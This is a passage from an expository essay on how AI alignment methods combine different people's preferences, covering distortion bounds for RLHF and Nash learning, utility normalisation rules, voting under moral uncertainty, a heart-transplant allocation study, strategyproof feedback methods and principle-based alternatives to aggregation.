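Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves the lowest possible distortion. (It uses Nash's concept of equilibrium, not his product of gains.) Instead of fitting a reward, it sets up a game between two models. Each produces an output, and the model whose output people prefer wins. The trained model is the equilibrium strategy, which wins at least half the time on average against every other permitted model. That includes the model with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove the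 bound by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities between 0 and 1,

(chance of picking x over y) − ½ ≤ β[L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)],

where L is 1/4, the curve's slope at its centre, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Averaging over users and outputs, the left side is at least 0 when x comes from the trained model and y from the best one. The best model's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the trained model's, and L/ℓ equals the lower bound above.

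If Ann and Ben always pick the output they prefer, Nash learning doesn't determine whether to produce A or B. Neither loses to any other output, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training puts all the probability on the output with the highest Borda score, and the distortion can be about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues proved only that the distortion is at most on the order of β². For elections where people submit noisy rankings of all the options, Alipour and Goyal later lowered this limit to twice the bound above, which is 4.7 when β is 4.6.

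The penalty can make matters much worse. Take three outputs, x, y and z, with β at 4.6. For 95% of users, z is worth 1, x is worth 0.22 and y is worth 0. For the other 5%, y is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The original model hardly ever produces z, and the penalty keeps it that way, but training can shift probability freely between x and y. Suppose z appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as x or y. The rewards of x and y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat z. Because of the 5% who value it, y wins 5.9% of the time, while x wins 5.1%. So y gets the higher reward, even though about 70% of users would pick x over y, and training favours an output with an average utility of 0.05 over one with 0.21. As β grows, an exponentially smaller minority is enough to produce this result, so the distortion grows exponentially.

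This example depends on comparing outputs that the original model rarely produces. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits how large a reward can be, and find that its distortion is at most of the order of β when the compared outputs come from the original model. This is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The earlier result is therefore better read as evidence against collecting comparisons of outputs the model rarely produces than as evidence against RLHF in general.

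Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between chatbots and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

### What the shared noise assumes

The limit of 1 on utilities and the shared β are both assumptions about how different people's utilities compare, though they look merely technical. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his β would not change his choices, so using the same β for everyone makes choice noise the common unit, as it was when we counted just-noticeable differences.

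Suppose Ann picks A over B 90% of the time and Ben picks B over A 75% of the time. If both have the same β, Ann's preference is twice as strong as Ben's, and A has the higher total utility. If Ben gives the same answers but is more careless than Ann, so that his β is a third of hers, his preference is one and a half times as strong as hers, and B has the higher total utility.

Gölz and colleagues note that their limit on utilities is weaker than unit-sum or unit-range, since it caps people's ranges without making them equal. In the example behind the lower bound, most users have a range of only 0.01. The zero–one rule would stretch that range to 1, and the special output's average would still be 0.023 while every other output's would be 0.977. On that scale, the special output is by far the worst, and a method that ignores it makes no mistake. Such a method therefore loses more than half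 of the possible utility if we accept that the majority hardly cares, and none if we use the zero–one rule instead.

Distortion also requires comparable zeros, which a utilitarian ranking doesn't need. Adding 1 to every utility in that example doesn't change which output is best, but it lowers the ratio from 2.34 to 1.01.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that statisticians often model this by giving each annotator a separate β while keeping one reward for everybody. This treats an inconsistent annotator as careless rather than indifferent. If both β and the utilities can vary between people, choices reveal only their product, and separating them requires a further assumption.

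One can avoid this assumption by settling for a weaker guarantee. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) offers guarantees for separate groups of users. Those about how well a model does in a group's comparisons hold however people's choices depend on their utilities, but those about welfare require the Bradley–Terry model.

### Asking for more than one choice

Some of the information is lost because each person answers only one question. A population where everyone is indifferent produces a 50–50 result, and so does one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. If we ask everyone the same question twice, and they answer independently each time, indifferent people give the same answer half the time, while people with strong preferences nearly always do.

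Halpern and colleagues report two recent studies, by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. Developers could then maximise average utility or a measure that favours more equal outcomes, such as Nash's product. Both results require further assumptions about how utilities depend on an output's features.

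Those assumptions matter, because asking the same question twice doesn't always help. In the example of the short and long answers, 37% of people in each population pick the short answer twice and 37% pick the long one twice. Only a third round separates the populations. In the first, 28% pick the short answer all three times and 33% pick the long one all three times, while in the second these figures are reversed.

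The method also has to keep track of who gave which answers. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any rule that gives an output at most an equal share of the probability when that output loses to every other by majority vote. Both Borda and Nash learning satisfy this condition. To do better, a method must sometimes favour an output that loses every majority vote, because the few people who prefer it do so strongly.

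Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three outputs. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, cited by Halpern and colleagues, found that under suitable conditions such choices reveal almost everything about the distribution of preferences, while pairwise choices don't. Developers could also record how long people take to answer, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. Federico Echenique and colleagues have developed methods for using these times. But some people read faster than others, so putting response times on a common scale requires an assumption much like the shared β.

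All these methods can improve our estimates of how strongly a person prefers one output to another, relative to the noise in that person's answers. But even with unlimited answers from Ann and Ben, we couldn't tell whether the same amount of noise corresponds to the same amount of utility for both.

Aouad and colleagues keep the single comparison and change how the reward model learns from it. They show that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's utilities if the differences between outputs' features are normally distributed. A person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with clearer preferences count for less. The variance on a pair of outputs is 0.25 for someone who picks each half the time, but about 0.01 for someone who picks one of them 99% of the time.

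An alternative, the sign estimator, penalises the reward model only when it ranks a pair differently from the annotator, regardless of the size of the difference in reward. With enough data, the model's ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, if a single ranking can do so. This ranking is also the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an output more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. When two outputs have the same average utility, these deviations cancel and people choose each output half the time. Raising one output's average then gives it a majority.

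Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. Its ranking disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training, which is a useful improvement for a small change to the training procedure. But in their example with 70% of people on one side and 30% on the other, preferences aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator picks the wrong option too.

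## Scaling rules in AI systems that serve several people

A single reward model merges everyone's answers, so nobody has to decide whose preferences are stronger. Developers can instead keep a separate utility function for each person, or for each moral theory the system should consider, but they then have to choose a common scale explicitly to combine these functions when the system acts.

### Scaling over an agent's policies

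An artificial agent may face thousands of decisions, and its designers need one option set that covers them all. Stuart Armstrong proposed using the agent's policies. A policy specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. Each policy gives each person an expected utility, so we can compute a range, mean or variance over policies just as we did over options A to D. The mean and variance also require a probability for each policy, and the simplest choice is to treat all policies as equally likely.

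This gives each person one weight for all the agent's decisions. But a policy can respond to details that nobody cares about, and these details affect some of the rules. Suppose a household robot is equally likely to face a choice that only Ann cares about and one that only Ben cares about. Each choice is between two actions, and the better one is worth one unit to the person who cares about it. Ann's and Ben's expected utilities each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across the four possible policies.

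Suppose that whenever the robot faces Ben's choice, it also observes whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than usual. A policy can respond to the colour, so there are now eight policies. Half of them make a different choice for each colour, which gives Ben a middling result. The standard deviation of his utility across the policies falls to 0.18, so variance normalisation raises his weight by 41%, which matters as soon as he and Ann disagree about something. If the robot could distinguish ten thousand equally likely colours, Ben's weight would rise a hundredfold. The zero–one rule isn't affected, because the values of Ben's best and worst policies haven't changed.

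Armstrong also tested whether duplicate options matter and whether reversing someone's preferences changes their weight. The zero–one rule passed every test that any of the rules passed, but he was uneasy about it because it measures everyone's utility from the worst policy the agent could follow. It isn't clear why that policy should matter if the agent will never follow it, and using it as the baseline may invite extortion. He preferred max–mean because an agent's job is to improve on what a random policy would achieve, but max–mean fails the tests for duplicates and reversals, so he reported no clear winner.

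### Moral theories and runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, implemented variance normalisation in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. Each agent had two reward functions, one for a utilitarian theory that counts all harms and one for a rule-based theory that counts only the harms the agent causes. It also had a fixed credence in each theory.

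In their method, called variance voting, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

c₁Q₁(a)/σ₁ + c₂Q₂(a)/σ₂.

Here cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(a) is the expected total reward under theory i if the agent takes action a and then follows its compromise policy. To get σᵢ, we take the variance of Qᵢ across the available actions, average it over the situations the agent encounters, and take the square root. Averaging removes the problem with the star, because splitting one situation into two equally likely versions doesn't change the average.

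Their other method, Nash voting, doesn't need a common scale. A separate learning program represents each theory and gets a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, then takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, ideally until none can gain by voting differently. Multiplying a theory's rewards by 100 doesn't change which votes serve it best, so the theory gains no influence.

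Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can choose among three actions.

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Rule-based theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
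| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, even though doing so looks like a reasonable compromise when X is large. In a single dilemma, leftover votes are useless, so each program spends its whole budget, and the theory with more credence gets its favourite action. For the same reason, the result in a simpler version with two actions was the same whether two people or a hundred were in danger. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

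Variance voting chose the compromise, diverting the trolley. If the agent only ever faces this dilemma with X = 10 and has equal credence in both theories, the scaled utilities, measured from each theory's mean, add up to 0.97 for diverting the trolley, −0.43 for doing nothing and −0.55 for pushing the man.

But under variance voting, adding an option that ranks last under both theories can change the agent's choice. In another version, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person, do nothing, or press a "doomsday" button, which is worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one. With X = 10 and no doomsday button, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the button raises this threshold to about 77%, because most of the utilitarian theory's variance now comes from doomsday. The agent could ignore an option that ranks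 last under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases.

They regarded the two methods as points on a spectrum of compromises and recommended neither for general use. They suggested a different line of research, in which researchers would ask human experts what an uncertain agent should do in various situations and infer a common scale from the answers.

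Some later designs avoid an exchange rate between theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the designer ranks the theories, and a lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked ones are indifferent. In one example, an agent can either steal insulin or wait. If the absolutist theory ranks first, the agent waits, however much good the theft would do. If the two theories rank equally, the designer needs some other way to choose.

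*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that no fixed order of importance fits every case. A child's welfare may matter more than keeping a promise in one situation and less in another. This objection is weaker against a weighted sum, where keeping a serious promise can outweigh a small benefit to a child, but it still applies if the weight should depend on the situation. Other work, including *Accounting for Context* (2026), examines the credences that Ecoffet and Lehman held fixed.

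### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 members of academic communities what the American system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each respondent compared about 40 pairs of outcomes for the whole system, and the comparisons covered six objectives. One outcome might offer more years of life per donor heart and fewer deaths on the waiting list, while the other gave more hearts to disadvantaged patients.

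The researchers scaled each of the six objectives from 0 to 1 and assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of people's answers to ten further questions. On average, years of life gained had a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance a heart travels 0.04.

The researchers had to normalise each person's weights before averaging them. In an appendix, they treat each person's weights as a vector and scale it to Euclidean length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. They add that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1, as in the averages above. The two methods are equivalent for one person, but they can rank policies differently when we average across people.

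Suppose there are only two objectives, years of life and equal access. Ann cares only about years of life, while Ben cares about both in the ratio 3 to 4. Policy P scores 0.69 on years of life and 0.4 on access, and policy Q scores 0.6 on both.

| Normalisation | Ann's weights | Ben's weights | Average | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal length | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
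| Weights sum to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.607 | 0.600 |

Q wins if the weight vectors are scaled to equal length, and P wins if each person's weights are scaled to sum to 1. Equal length favours people who care about several things, because it gives their weights a larger total. Under that scaling, Ann's weights add up to 1 and Ben's to 1.4, and the weights of someone who cared equally about all six of the study's objectives would add up to 2.4.

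Making each person's weights sum to 1 applies the zero–one rule, described earlier, to every conceivable combination of scores. An imaginary policy with a perfect score on everything is then worth 1 to each person, and one that scores 0 on everything is worth 0. Giving each person's weight vector the same length is equivalent to the equal-variance rule, also described earlier, if the scores vary independently and by the same amount.

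The choice of normalisation probably makes little difference to the study's main finding. The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise average utility and tested it on historical data from 2019. It did better than the current American policy on every objective except the distance hearts travel. Measured by the elicited utilities, it achieved 95% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current policy. The normalisation matters more when comparing policies with similar scores. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%. It gained slightly more years of life than the trained policy but gave fewer transplants to disadvantaged patients, so someone who weighted these objectives differently could prefer it.

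### An open-ended list of options

The transplant study needed a structure like the short list of objectives that the researchers had worked out with clinicians. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if two people can have any preferences that favour more of each objective, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

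There is no agreed list of the features that matter to people in a general-purpose assistant's answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted separate linear utilities for 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. They described each answer by 15 features derived from its text. They don't claim that 15 are enough, and their guarantees cover only what the features capture. If the list omits someone's main concern, equalising the range or variance of people's utilities stretches that person's minor concerns to fill the whole scale.

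Even with an agreed list of objectives, someone must decide where 0 and 1 lie on each one. If we double the range of distances that a heart could travel, everyone's weight on distance must double to describe the same preferences. Normalising then shrinks the weights that people who care about distance place on everything else, so they have less influence on those other objectives.

A general-purpose system also gains options as its abilities grow. A robot that learns to drive can do worse things than before. If we apply the zero–one rule to its policies, people who are especially afraid of crashes lose influence over how it cleans the kitchen. We could fix the scale before the robot learns to drive, but the scale would then leave out some of the most serious decisions.

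### Which decisions will come up

Variance normalisation also needs a distribution over decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman used the situations their agent encountered, which is practical but circular, since the weights affect the agent's behaviour and therefore which situations it encounters. If Ben's weight is high, a robot may spend its time where only his interests are at stake. That raises the variance of his utilities, which lowers his weight, so the robot goes elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the weights never settle, though this didn't happen in their experiments.

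Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about hypothetical outcomes. The resulting weights don't depend on which policies are currently possible, so they remain usable when medical practice or the supply of hearts changes. This works because the six objectives stay the same.

A chatbot's users determine which decisions come up. If its developer launches a popular coding tool, decisions about code become more common. Someone with strong views about code then has a larger variance in utility, and so less weight on questions about medicine or politics. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that developers know or can approximate the distribution of requests, and acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. A developer could keep the weights stable by fixing a distribution in advance and publishing it. But people who care most about requests whose frequency it underestimates would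 gain influence, and users could reasonably ask why the developer's forecast should determine how much influence each person has.

### Who belongs to the group

Under the zero–one rule with a fixed list of options, adding a person to the sum doesn't change anyone else's scale. It can under some other rules, such as the version described earlier that computes each person's range over undominated options only, under which A and B tie. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Ben and cares only about getting D, so she is indifferent between A and B. D is now undominated because no other option is as good for her. Ann's worst undominated option is therefore D instead of B, which widens her range, and B now beats A by 1.1 to 1.

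Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard training on pooled comparisons already settles the more basic question of who is in the group. Suppose an AI system chooses between two answers with the probabilities that its fitted reward implies, and its users ask the same kinds of questions as the annotators saw. In the paper's linear model, the system then affects each person's welfare exactly as if it picked a random annotator for every question and followed that annotator's choice. If Ann has answered three times as many comparisons as Ben, she counts three times as much.

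In the transplant study, the average included only people who finished the questionnaire. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions on average. Excluding them is reasonable in a demonstration with 26 volunteers, but in a national allocation system, people who don't finish a long questionnaire may have different priorities from those who do. A general-purpose system has a harder problem, because its users change from day to day and its actions affect people who have never used it.

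### Honest reports

Ecoffet and Lehman could calculate each theory's preferences from its reward function, but a system that serves people has to ask people for theirs, and they may exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied this problem for groups whose members each compare pairs of outputs, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They modelled each person's reward as a weighted sum of the outputs' features. Under one existing method, one person who misreports their preferences can make the trained system almost worthless to the group. In their example, that person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody.

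A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k people can end up with as little as 1/k of the highest possible average utility. They use a voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person's favourite may be bad for everyone else, and both options may be nearly worthless. For a group of 26, as in the transplant study, a strategyproof method could guarantee at most 4% of the highest possible average utility.

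They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates the weight each person puts on each feature and takes the median across people. Someone already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method picks the policy whose worst result across the plausible medians is best. The incentive to lie shrinks as each person answers more comparisons.

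This method assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. If we ignore estimation errors, the best policy then depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It resists exaggeration largely by ignoring how strongly people feel, which a common scale was supposed to preserve.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, another rule that discards this information. It picks a person with fixed probabilities and does whatever that person likes best. Nobody has a reason to lie, and multiplying Ben's utilities by 100 has no effect because his favourite stays the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can usually reproduce the rule's average effects by varying its answers, so developers don't need a separate model for each person.

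The rule can do arbitrarily badly by a utilitarian standard when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited on four sets of real choices, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about what was better and differed in how strongly they seemed to prefer it. In such cases the choice of scaling rule matters little, because any positive weights give much the same result. But the study measured strength of preference by how consistently people chose, so its estimates of the loss also depend on treating choice noise as a common unit.

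### When people make different predictions

The rules so far also assume that everyone agrees about the likely effects of the system's actions. When Carol and Dan disagreed about the weather, both accepted a gamble because each expected to win. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens when people with different beliefs build a machine that will observe the world and act for them over time.

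In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, which is more than the 20 they would get by sharing.

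A robot that always gives them equal weight would share the cake whatever it saw, because two halves total 40 and a whole cake only 30. Critch proves that no fixed weights produce the agreement that both prefer. To make an agreement that neither person could improve on without hurting the other, the robot has to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o],

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, o is everything the robot has observed so far, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to those observations in light of the robot's actions, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is the utility that person i would now expect.

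The probabilities appear because Alice and Bob judge the agreement in advance. The robot's action after seeing red has a weight of 90% in Alice's expected utility and 10% in Bob's. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and sharing it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

Over time, influence shifts towards whoever makes better predictions. Suppose Ann gives a 60% probability to each of twenty things the machine observes, and Ben gives each 50%. Her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If two people always make the same predictions, their weights never change, and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

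Critch describes the agreement as a way of settling bets, which makes sense when Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and both want to bet. The agreement is less attractive for a public system. If Ann turns out to be better at predicting the machine's observations, Ben may need medical care as much as before, but the machine will give his needs a thirty-eighth of their former relative weight. Brandl's rule of averaging beliefs would make the robot share the cake, because it ignores agreements that depend on each person expecting to win. Averaging seems the better choice for a service that people can't easily leave, although it means rejecting a bet that everyone wants.

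The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only one of its owners also satisfies the formula, as Critch notes, so Ann and Ben still need a scaling rule or a bargain to set the weights before the machine starts. Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem because people might overstate how well they would do without an agreement, or misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to them.

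### Principles and roles instead of sums

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that adding up utilities is the wrong aim. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe AI alignment as a question of treating people's claims fairly. They argue that developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable. They conclude that systems should follow principles that come from a fair process.

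This approach handles some cases better than a sum of normalised utilities. In the sick child's case, the zero–one rule gave the wrong answer until we added options that nobody could choose. A principle that puts urgent medical needs before toys gives the right answer with no added options, and all five families could accept it without agreeing on a unit of utility.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may be impossible to place on one scale even for a single person. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Similarly, a human translator working for both Ann and Ben tries to translate accurately for both, without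 finding out which of them cares more about the conversation.

A defender of aggregation can reply that, by Harsanyi's theorem, principles and roles merely leave the weights implicit. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents must obey the vNM axioms, which the theorem assumes, so this reply won't persuade them. The reply also doesn't show that designers should start by choosing weights. They might find it easier to agree on principles and then work out which weights these imply.

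Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of utilities but don't let anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. The solution is the same as if they had given extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Some floors require no comparison between people. For example, we need only a person's own utilities to check whether they do at least as well as they would if the system chose at random, or whether they lose more than a tenth of the most they could have gained. In the data on chatbot answers, maximising the sum left some people worse off than random choice would have. A floor prevented this but lowered the average.

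Comparisons are harder to avoid when claims of the same kind conflict. Gabriel and Keeling's fair process and the negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose both need rules about who takes part and what happens if they can't agree, and the musicians' dispute showed how much can depend on what happens without agreement. Even after people agree on a system's role, that role may include weighing their interests against each other. An assistant that drafts letters can usually follow its user's instructions within agreed limits, but a system that allocates donor hearts has to decide how many years of life to give up for more equal access. The standards for its role would have to include that exchange rate.
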